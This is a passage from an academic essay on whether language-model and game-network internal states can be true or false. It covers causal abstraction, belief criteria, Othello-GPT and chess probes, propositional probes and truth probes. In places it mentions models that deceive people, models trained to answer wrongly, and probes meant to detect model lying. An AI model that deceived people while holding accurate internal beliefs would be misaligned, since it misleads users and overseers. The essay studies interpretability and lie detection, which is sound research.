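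Giving the right answers is not enough to show that a network follows the algorithm, since it might have reached them in another way. The algorithm must also predict what happens when someone changes the network's internal states. Suppose both pairs match, so the network answers "yes". An experimenter replaces the values of the second pair's units with values from a run in which that pair did not match. According to the algorithm, the two checks now disagree, so the answer should become "no". If the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every change of this kind, it is a causal abstraction of the network. The paper writes this condition as

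τ(Run(*L<sub>i</sub>*)) = Run(*H<sub>ω(i)</sub>*)

*L<sub>i</sub>* is the network after change *i*, and *H<sub>ω(i)</sub>* is the algorithm after the corresponding change. The function τ translates the network's numbers into the algorithm's values. The formula means that changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

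The algorithm's steps are harder to locate in a trained network than in the hand-built one. Geiger and colleagues looked for them in a network that had learned the task and found no groups of units that matched. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer, which means measuring the activations along new axes that each combine many units. The vehicle for "these two are the same" was therefore a pattern across units.

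The paper describes an imagined network that follows this algorithm almost perfectly but mistakes two different shapes for the same shape. Suppose its units ignore differences smaller than 0.5. If the first pair is 3 and 3 and the second is 5 and 5.2, all four units give zero and the network answers "yes" instead of "no". Changing the state for the second pair to "different" would correct the answer, so it is natural to say that the network misrepresented 5 and 5.2 as the same.

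But an algorithm that checks whether two numbers are within 0.5 of each other fits this network better, and on this description the state was correct and only the answer was wrong. Choosing between the two algorithms is the same problem as deciding whether the heater's state means "warm" or "warm or sunlit". The paper suggests that we might prefer the algorithm that checks for sameness if the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, or if that algorithm is simpler. Simplicity favors it if the network fails on one odd pair, but "within 0.5" is hardly more complicated than "the same", so here we need to know what training rewarded.

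In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow any translation between a network's numbers and an algorithm's values, however contrived, then under mild conditions any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. This makes the choice of algorithm look even less constrained. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts this broad notion of implementation but argues that a good explanation should also help us predict what the network will do with new inputs. Suppose a network has learned to compare shapes and faces, and we replace the faces with arrows. If two arrows pointing up put it into the same state as two smiling faces did, and it answers correctly, we have better evidence that the state represents sameness in general.

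### Could Hobbes still call this an error?

Hobbes's prudent man errs when he expects something to follow and it doesn't. The network's state, by contrast, is wrong about the pair the network has already received, whatever happens next, and correcting that state would correct the answer. The state can also occur for any number of matching pairs, so it is general in a way Hobbes thought only names could be.

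Hobbes could still refuse to call the state false. Someone who imagines that the sun is in the water is also wrong, but Hobbes calls this a tacit error rather than a falsehood because no words are involved. He could add that researchers supplied the words "the same", so any falsehood belongs to their description. This reply is reasonable as long as "within 0.5" fits the network equally well. But if tests on new inputs and the network's training both favour "the same", the state has a correctness condition and fails to meet it, even if we don't call it false.

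### When does a representation count as a belief?

A state could pass all of these tests without being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal representation of truth to be belief-like, and a representation can meet each to varying degrees.

The first criterion is accuracy. If a model's beliefs explain why it does well, most of them should be true, at least about facts we expect it to know. Herrmann and Levinstein start with easy facts, just as someone interpreting an unfamiliar language starts with sentences about whether it is raining. But a state could also match these facts by tracking which claims are easy to check online rather than which are true. When they added sentences with "not" to a set of common facts, the accuracy of an earlier kind of truth probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

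Coherence is about how a probe's readings for different sentences fit together. If the readings indicate that the model gives "Paris is in France" a high probability, they should indicate a low one for "Paris is not in France". Changing the order of two sentences joined by "and" should not change the reading. Experimenters can test coherence even when nobody knows the facts. For instance, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities for the two claims should add up to one. However, Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a state tracking what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

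Uniformity means that one way of reading the model's beliefs works across topics, such as cities, numbers and people. Without uniformity, researchers could not rely on a probe trained on familiar facts where they don't already know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is a practical requirement. A model might represent truth differently for each topic, and its states could still be true or false, though they would be much harder for us to read.

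Finally, the model must use the state as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella when it rains. If an experimenter pushes its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should recommend something else, such as holding up a newspaper. This is harder to test than the use of grammatical information, because what a model does with a belief depends on its goals. For example, a model that is trying to deceive people also needs accurate beliefs, but it will give different answers from an honest one.

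Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant here, because a state that marks statements as true or false could mark one wrongly. Their argument holds once we know that the state marks truth rather than plausibility.

Hofweber and colleagues also require that a state be defective if it is false for it to count as a belief. Tests of accuracy or use can't establish this by themselves. Someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant, for example, has done nothing wrong if they aren't one. They argue that a model with only pre-training has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world, because pre-training sets only the task of predicting text. Training that rewards truthful answers could turn those states into beliefs.

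### Do these states guide what models do?

Two studies from 2026 approach this question from opposite directions, one through activations and the other through behaviour.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave two models questions with two competing answers. For example, a prompt might claim that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. The researchers took activations from the model while it reasoned in writing and used them to replace the activation for "x" in a separate run that began "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. Their score is the share of activations that led to the model's original answer minus the share that led to the rival.

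For factual questions, Gemma 3 27B had a median score of 0.45 when the prompt suggested no rival answer. The score was 0.34 when the prompt merely mentioned the rival, as in "New York is a city", and −0.35 when the prompt asserted that the rival was the answer. The model's activations therefore responded much more strongly to the false claim than to the name alone. Llama 3.3 70B's median score also fell, but it stayed positive at 0.21.

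The researchers then took an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly during the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. This moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50% by chance. The model could still give the same answer as before, even when the balance moved as intended.

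This is good evidence that the activations affect the model's output, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept, but the concept *New York* is neither true nor false. Adding its representation may only make the model more likely to write "New York", whatever the question. A stricter test would be to ask the model which river runs through the capital of France. If the intervention made the model treat New York as the capital, its answer should shift from the Seine towards the Hudson.

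The other study checks whether many answers fit together but does not look at activations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 3 estimates of probability and 13 decisions. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula is

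logit P(yes) = *α<sub>j</sub>* + *β<sub>j</sub>* × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and *β<sub>j</sub>* must be positive, so that a stronger belief makes the model more likely to say "yes". This restriction matters because a formula that could fit any behaviour would provide no evidence about belief.

Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the probability estimates and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which were also often more reluctant to act when the researchers described a decision as a bet. A bet that wins two points if a player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise is worth taking if the probability that the player is the werewolf is above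 one third. The strongest models used roughly the same threshold whether the researchers described it as a bet, as a probability or as the cost of different mistakes.

These results meet much of the demand for coherence and connect the models' stated probabilities with their decisions. But *z* summarizes outputs, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether any internal state corresponds to it. To connect the two kinds of evidence, an experimenter could find an activation that predicts *z*, change that activation, and see whether all 16 answers change as a change in belief would require.

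Some of what *z* measures may also depend on what the model has already written. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models write several pieces of reasoning about a case, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. In those cases the model seems to have formed part of its view while writing, so an activation from before then might not contain the belief that guided its decision.

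## Can a system that never produces language have true or false states?

A network that has only processed a board game can't have gotten the content of its states from human sentences. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied example, Othello-GPT, which was trained only on lists of moves.

### A network that learned from lists of moves

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. With letters for rows and numbers for columns, black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. Black can open at C5, because the white disc on D5 then lies between C5 and E5.

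The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a board. In games that were not in its training data, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another network without any games that open at C5. That network's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

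They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares when the network was trained, and about 25% or more when it was untrained. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe might itself be computing the state of the board instead of reading it from the network.

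*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry by changing each disc's label from black or white to "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). A linear probe for these new labels was almost perfectly accurate. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so a linear probe for "black" fails if the network encodes ownership.

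| How the state of a square was predicted | Best accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Most common state of that square at that point in a game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

If the "mine" state for D5 represents anything, its truth condition depends on whose turn it is, much as the truth of "I am in Paris" depends on who says it. The same state can be true after one move and false after the next, even if the disc on D5 stays the same color.

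### Changing the encoded board

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a different state for one square. Without changing the list of moves, they then checked which moves the network predicted.

Suppose someone edits the opening position in this way so that D5 is black. Black can no longer play at C5 or D6, since neither move would trap anything. E3 and F4 are still legal, and F3 becomes legal because it traps the white disc on E4 against D5. With three legal moves on the edited board, the experimenters would take the network's three most probable moves and count the illegal ones among them, plus the legal ones left out. If the edit had no effect and the network predicted C5, D6 and E3, it would make four errors.

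In 1,000 positions from possible games, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06. (The edited opening can't be reached either, because every game starts with two discs of each colour.) Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors.

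After an edit, the network predicts moves that would be right if D5 were black, as we would expect if it misrepresented D5. But the experimenters caused this mistake. To find a natural case of misrepresentation, they would need Harding's test, which starts from a mistake the network makes by itself.

In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after an edit restored the disc's real colour, and the change lasted only when they repeated the edit at later layers. Later layers can restore the colour because they also receive activations from earlier moves, which the edit did not change. Wu holds that a system must itself detect when its representations are wrong, and this restoration comes close to meeting that requirement without language. However, the layer may write the colour again regardless of what the activation already contains, in which case it does not detect an error.

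### A model of the board or a set of shortcuts?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the network must be keeping track of the board. The network has to work out the squares from the whole list of moves at once. Nanda and colleagues explain that updating the board after every move, as a person does, would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, and the network has eight. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a version with one layer.

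Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, all the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the whole board could. The network may use simpler rules when few squares are empty. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so it seems to use more than one method. In 2024, jylin04 and colleagues described its computations as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb instead of one coherent model.

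Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the opposite view. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves and found that they could map one model's activations onto another's with high similarity. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and take this as stronger evidence for a model of the board than the earlier probes provided. But networks that learn from the same games could also share the same shortcuts, so their similarity doesn't show that they all represent the board. Even after training on the full set of random games, the models made errors in 2.8% to 6.2% of cases when they had to produce two moves in a row, compared with less than 0.1% for a single move.

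In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the question by giving trained networks a new task. They assigned each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few examples, and repeated this with many sets of labels. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so a network that relies on the board should give those orders the same label. It should also treat different positions differently.

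Vafa and colleagues tested an Othello transformer, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.703 for treating identical positions alike and 0.624 for distinguishing different ones. An untrained transformer that learned the same labels scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict Othello moves had not made the transformer more likely to use the board for a new task. Networks tended instead to group positions with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained Mamba networks, which have a different design, to output the board, the boards often had some discs wrong but still gave exactly the right set of legal moves.

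This is consistent with the editing experiments, which tested the task the networks had originally learned. A network may use the colour of D5 to decide whether C5 is legal without being able to use it for anything else. But this does make the content of the network's states less certain. If a state occurs whenever black can play at C5, whatever the rest of the board looks like, it may represent only that C5 is legal, which can still be true or false. Shortcuts therefore cast more doubt on the claim that a network represents the whole position than on the claim that it represents anything at all.

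Vafa and colleagues trained another network to predict the orbits of simulated planets from their coordinates, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. A different formula best described the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample it was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, which does not depend on distance at all. The network could be right about a planet's position without representing the force that moves the planet.

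### What chess networks encode

Researchers have looked in chess networks for concepts that human players use. According to *Chess-World-Model* (2026), Karvonen investigated in 2024 whether networks trained on lists of chess moves represent the board and the players' skill. Li and colleagues mention evidence that AlphaZero, a program with the board and rules built in, develops recognisable strategic concepts.

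In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks, with probes that classify each square as empty or by the kind and colour of its piece, 13 classes in all. The networks trained on the largest collections of games made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. They then wrote opponents that play only legal moves but try to force the network into an illegal one. The strongest opponent chooses the move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in 97.2% of attempts against one network, which was trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token.

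A different opponent chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, these moves should have caused many illegal replies. They forced an illegal reply in 54.1% of attempts against the same network, whereas random moves did so in 67.3%. Among the networks with the most training data, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves this opponent forced would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. (The paper's caption and text define this share in opposite ways, but only the caption's definition fits the conclusion.) In most cases, then, the network made a move that was illegal even on the decoded board.

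Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in the choice of move. Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion for every layer, because their probes read only the last one. A network may already have used the board by that point and no longer need it. In Othello-GPT, too, the nonlinear probe's error rate rose from 1.7% in the seventh layer to 4.6% in the eighth, and the successful edits started in the middle layers. Similar edits in the middle layers of these chess networks would be a better test. Until someone makes them, a correctly decoded chessboard shows that the information is present, but not that the network itself represents the board in a way that could cause mistaken moves.

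The networks with the least training data are better places to look for natural misrepresentation. In 26% to 58% of the cases where these networks made an illegal move, the move would have been legal on the decoded board. Some of those matches may be coincidences, since a badly decoded board can allow many moves. Researchers could test these cases by correcting the board and checking whether the network's move becomes legal.

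### True, or only accurate?

Suppose a network encodes 63 of the 64 squares on a game board correctly and gets D5 wrong. As a map of the position, the encoding is about 98.4% accurate. But if its content is "this is the position", that content is false, because one wrong disc makes it a different position.

Many boards can therefore be false as a whole even when accuracy on single squares is high. A probe with 98.3% accuracy per square makes about one mistake per 64-square board. If its mistakes were independent, it would get every square right on only 0.983<sup>64</sup>, or about 33%, of boards. At 99.6% accuracy per square, it would do so on about 77%. In practice, mistakes probably cluster in difficult positions, which would leave more boards entirely correct. Some mistakes may also come from the probe rather than the network.

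The two standards are compatible. The state for D5 is right or wrong about one disc, and the proportion of squares that are right gives the accuracy of the whole board. It matters more whether the network uses the states of single squares or a state of the whole board. Li and colleagues measured how much changing each square affected the network's top move. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered most were the ones that made the move legal. An error about a distant corner would usually make no difference. It is therefore safer to attribute truth conditions to the states of single squares than to one state for the whole position, especially if the network works by many separate rules.

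It is harder to call a state true or false when it encodes a quantity that varies continuously. If a network encodes a planet's distance as 1.02 when it is really 1.00, the claim that the distance is exactly 1.02 is false, but the claim that it is 1.02 to within 5% is true. We can't tell from the number alone which claim to attribute to the state, but sometimes we can tell from how the network uses the number. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network assigns each coordinate to one of 7,000 intervals between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Each interval is about 0.014 units wide, so a prediction either falls in the right one or it doesn't. Without such a cut-off, "accurate to within 2%" describes the state better than "true" or "false".

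### Can there be a proposition without "not"?

Chalmers would count even an encoded board as true or false. His *generalised* propositional attitudes include ordinary ones, such as belief and desire, but also attitudes we can attribute to a system without a mind, such as modelling something or having it as a goal. Their content need not be structured like a sentence. For example, a bee that senses its surroundings can be seen as endorsing a spatial layout, which is either accurate or inaccurate.

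We can write the content of a board state as a set of positions. The content of "D5 is white" is the set of all positions with a white disc on D5. The content of the whole encoded board is the set of positions that meet all 64 such conditions, one for each square, and it is true if the actual position is in that set. Chalmers thinks the editing experiments make it more plausible that Othello-GPT has attitudes with such contents. Since these attitudes don't require a mind, the network can have them even if it fails Davidson's condition that a thinker must be able to interpret others.

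A critic could object that a set of positions is only our way of describing the network. In the sentence "D5 is white", one part picks out a square and another describes it. We can replace either part or negate the whole sentence. If an encoded board allows neither predication nor negation, the critic would say, it contains no proposition, however well it matches the game.

The network has something like predication, but in a rigid form. Nanda and colleagues' probe uses separate directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each square, and it doesn't show that "mine" on D5 has anything in common with "mine" on E4. The network might therefore represent each of the 64 squares separately, with no parts that can be reused from one square to another. Chalmers describes a more flexible arrangement that Feng and colleagues found in language models. A model represents that Greg lives in Italy by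 linking its activations for Greg and Italy, and the same activation for Italy could be linked to someone else. But being able to recombine parts doesn't seem necessary for error, since a fuel gauge can be wrong about the tank even though it can't be made to measure anything else.

The network also has a limited substitute for negation. "Empty" excludes "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found that the direction for an empty square points almost directly away from the direction for a square where someone has played (a cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite). They interpret "empty" as "not played". But this reversal negates only that one property, whereas the word "not" can negate any claim. The encoded board also has no obvious way to represent that either D5 or D6 is white without specifying which.

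So the objection is right if a proposition must have parts that a system can freely combine, deny and join with "or". We should then call the encoded board accurate or inaccurate and reserve "true" for states with more structure. But the critic would still have to accept that the state for D5 has a condition for being correct and can fail to meet it. Chalmers's broader use of "true" covers such a state, but calling the state true in this sense does not imply that the network can reason with what it represents.

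### Are the moves already a language?

Othello-GPT may seem a poor example of a system without language, because it has the same design as a language model and Li and colleagues describe each game as a sentence drawn from a vocabulary of 60 words. Balogh and Jelasity likewise treat chess as a formal language, meaning a set of permitted sequences of symbols.

But sequences in such a language are valid or invalid, not true or false. "C5" makes a move, and an illegal move is not a false statement. A person can read a list of moves as a report that someone played at C5, but this requires a convention. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the reader has to know which square each token stands for and how each move changes the board, neither of which the network receives.

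Even with that convention, no token stands for black, white, "mine" or a disc that changes colour. The four central squares have no tokens, yet the probes can read who owns the discs on them. So the network's state for D5, one of those squares, cannot have come from a word for D5. At most, the network learned that state from patterns across the vocabulary as a whole. Someone could still call any sequence of symbols that follows rules a language, but then the claim that truth needs language would no longer mean that truth needs statements.

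### A board or a record of moves?

The list of moves and the rules together determine where every disc is, so any state that matches the board also matches some complicated fact about the list. For example, a state that matches "D5 is white" also matches "after these moves, the last change to D5 left it white". The network may therefore represent only the list it has received.

Part of a probe's success does come directly from the list. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring it with

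*U* = (*R* − *floor*) / (*ceiling* − *floor*)

Here *R* is the probe's score, the floor is the score achievable from a simple reading of the input, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input. *U* is the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves. For Othello, one possible floor is the score from assuming that discs never change colour, which requires only noting who played where. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on Othello, against a floor computed from the input alone. Some of their claims held up, but the input largely explained others, so a high probe score is not enough to show that a network has computed the board.

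The impossible positions are harder to explain as records of moves, because no list of legal moves leads to them. Yet after the edits, the network predicted the moves that would be legal there, so it can't have been using a state that represented a whole legal game. Each square's state might still record something about the moves that affected that square, and editing one could produce a combination that no game contains. Vafa and colleagues' results give this reading some support, because their transformer did not always treat two lists of moves alike when they led to the same position.

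An Othello position may also be nothing more than what the moves and the rules make it. A computer generated the 20 million random games, and nobody placed any discs. Two people playing by post without a board can still disagree about whether D5 is white, and one of them will be wrong. If the network's state for D5 is wrong, it is wrong in the same way. For these games, "D5 is white" and "these moves leave D5 white" mean nearly the same thing, so choosing between them matters less than it would for a sentence about Paris, which has a location regardless of what anyone writes.

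A chess player's moves are evidence of their skill but don't prove it. Suppose a network uses an internal estimate of skill to predict a player's next moves, and a grandmaster plays badly for an evening. The network's estimate might accurately reflect those moves and still be wrong about the grandmaster's skill.

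## Can the truth of a statement be read from a model's activations before it answers?

The sentence "The city of Paris is in Australia." makes a claim about the world, which a list of Othello moves does not. A language model that reads it could encode what the sentence says, and could also encode that it is false. Researchers have built propositional probes to recover what a model takes a text to say, and truth probes to recover whether the model treats a statement as true.

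### Who lives where

If features for *Alice*, *Bob*, *Laos* and *Peru* are all active in a network, we still don't know who lives where. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to recover the pairs as well as the concepts. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 further trained to follow instructions. Each text gives two people a country, an occupation and a food they like, which makes six propositions.

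Their method relies on an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt that the activation over a word like "Alice" is roughly the sum of two parts. One part encodes the word's content. The other works like a coloured tag, and the activation over "Laos" has a matching tag if the text says that Alice lives there. Decoding a text takes three steps:

1. Probes for names, countries, occupations and foods check the activation at each position for a known item, such as "Laos".
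2. A similarity score compares the tag on each attribute with the tag on each name.
3. Each attribute goes to the name whose tag matches best, which gives propositions such as "Alice lives in Laos".

To find where in the activations the network keeps the tags, Feng and colleagues first moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them. The tags then no longer indicated which country was Alice's, and the network gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5. They then changed the activation over a name by *x* and the activation over a country by *y*, and measured the probability of the right answer, *F*(*x*, *y*). The probability rises if *x* and *y* amount to matching tags. The second derivative ∇<sub>*x*</sub>∇<sub>*y*</sub>*F* measures this effect for all pairs of directions at once. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to hold the tags. When the researchers swapped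 only the part of two names' activations that lies along these directions, the model answered as if the two people had swapped countries, so the network uses the tags.

Feng and colleagues scored the probes by dividing the number of propositions that were both decoded and correct by the number that were decoded, correct, or both. If one of the six decoded propositions is wrong, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. Assigning attributes to the two people at random would get about half of them wrong and score 3/9, or 0.33. The researchers got the same score when they replaced the tag directions with random ones.

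| Text and condition | Score of the model's answers | Score of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations of the stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

In the last two conditions, the model's answers went wrong but the decoded propositions mostly stayed faithful to the text. However, the probes got all six propositions right for only 55% of the stories, and in Spanish that figure fell from 26% to 9% after the model learned to answer wrongly. The training therefore seems to have affected the internal state too, though much less than the answers.

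The probes use activations over the text, and information flows only forwards, so a question that comes after the text cannot affect those activations. If they have content, that content can't have come from the wrong answer that follows.

Feng and colleagues also looked at gender bias. A model might answer that a CEO is male even when the text makes clear that she is a woman. The tags were less biased than the answers but still biased, which suggests that stereotypes affect how the model represents the text as well as how it answers. If the tags link "CEO" to "male" when the text describes a woman, the network has misrepresented the text without any interference from an experimenter. Natural mistakes of this kind were hard to find in Othello-GPT. A good test would be to swap the mistaken tags and check whether the answer improves.

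The decoded propositions have less structure than the sentences they come from. The method infers the relation from the type of attribute, so a country always yields "lives in". It would not distinguish "Alice lives in Laos" from "Alice does not live in Laos". In a text about three people, the tags were also too noisy to separate the second person clearly from the third.

Probing may be harder still when a text describes changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about objects in seven boxes whose contents change. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from the activation at the final token. The model may keep the facts about each box at different positions and combine them only when a question requires it. If so, the propositions are spread over many activations, and no single activation represents the whole situation.

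A propositional probe recovers what a text says, so even a perfect one would not show whether the model treats the text as true. Alice is an invented person, so "Alice lives in Laos" is correct only in the sense that it matches the text. Given "The city of Paris is in Australia.", the probe should recover that claim whether or not the model treats it as false.

### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) explain in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* why tracking truth could help a network predict text. In their example, a text that contains "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, whereas a text that contains "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to turn to the other planets.

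Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network as a probe on five of the topics, and tested it on the sixth. With activations from layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, the probe was right about 71% of the time on average, ranging from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. The same kind of probe was right only 54% of the time with activations from BERT, an older language model, so the OPT-6.7b probe probably wasn't relying on the wording alone. OPT-6.7b's own answers were also right only 54% of the time when they gave it a few labelled examples and compared the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". Its activations seem to have carried information that its answers did not reflect, at least with those prompts.

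A model can produce a false sentence and then encode it as false without any intention to deceive. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model produces one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Their example is a sentence about Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. The names of many African countries begin with "the republic of", so a model may write those words. But Morocco is a kingdom, so no ending can make the sentence true, and the model writes "Niger". A probe might then correctly classify the finished sentence as false.

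In the same year, Kenneth Li, who led the first study of Othello-GPT, and colleagues used truth directions to change a model's answers. Their method, inference-time intervention, finds these directions in the network's attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. It then shifts the activations along these directions while the model answers. According to Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) in *Correctness Is a Direction*, the aim was to improve answers on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. If the method works, the directions affect what the model produces. But answering a question correctly is a different task from marking a statement as true, and a direction that makes answers generally more cautious could also improve them.

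In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein tested Azaria and Mitchell's early probe and found that it failed on sentences with "not". They concluded that it had learned something that correlated with truth in its training data but not elsewhere.

### Reading truth and changing it

Marks and Tegmark responded with simpler statements and stricter tests. Besides statements about cities, they used Spanish translations and comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They tested whether a probe trained on one topic would work on another. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on number comparisons using both "larger" and "smaller" correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations as true or false. The two kinds of statement share no obvious feature of wording.

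They also tried to rule out that these probes only detect likely text. They trained other probes on passages that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely one. These other probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on data where true statements tend to be unlikely, such as negated statements about cities.

Next, they tested whether the directions affect what a model does. The model read some labelled examples and then a new statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". The experimenters shifted the activations over the end of the new statement along a truth direction and measured how far this changed the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". For false statements, they calculated

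effect = (*D*<sub>shifted</sub> − *D*<sub>false</sub>) / (*D*<sub>true</sub> − *D*<sub>false</sub>)

Here *D* is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose *D* is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, a gap of 1.0. If shifting the false ones raises their *D* to 0.45, an increase of 0.85, the effect is 0.85 / 1.0, or 0.85. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones.

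The next table gives the effects for directions that run from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, except in the last row, where the directions run from unlikely text to likely text.

| Data used to find the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
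| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Shifting a model's activations along a direction found with statements about cities can make the model label a false translation as true. The model must therefore be using something that this shift affects in the activations it computes before it produces any label.

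The last row makes the result harder to interpret. The direction from unlikely to likely text is a poor guide to truth in general, yet adding it had almost as much effect on false statements as most of the truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated (0.95) for Spanish translations, but they list the result as unexplained. Conversely, adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but in the 13B model it made the direction much less effective at changing the label. So how well a direction separates true statements from false ones does not reliably predict how well it changes the model's verdict.

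### Why do probes fail on negated statements?

Marks and Tegmark found that a probe copes with "not" if its training data includes negated statements. This could mean that the network has one truth direction for all statements, or that it has separate ones for different types and the probe finds a compromise between them. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions account for most of what happens. They approximate the activation over the end of a statement as

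*a* = *μ* + *τ* **t**<sub>G</sub> + *τp* **t**<sub>P</sub>

In this formula, *μ* is the average activation for the topic, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, **t**<sub>G</sub>, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, **t**<sub>P</sub>, points from false to true for plain statements but from true to false for negated ones.

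| Statement | *τ*, the sign of the general part | *τp*, the sign of the polarity-sensitive part |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | + | + |
| "Paris is in Australia." | − | − |
| "Paris is not in France." | − | + |
| "Paris is not in Australia." | + | − |

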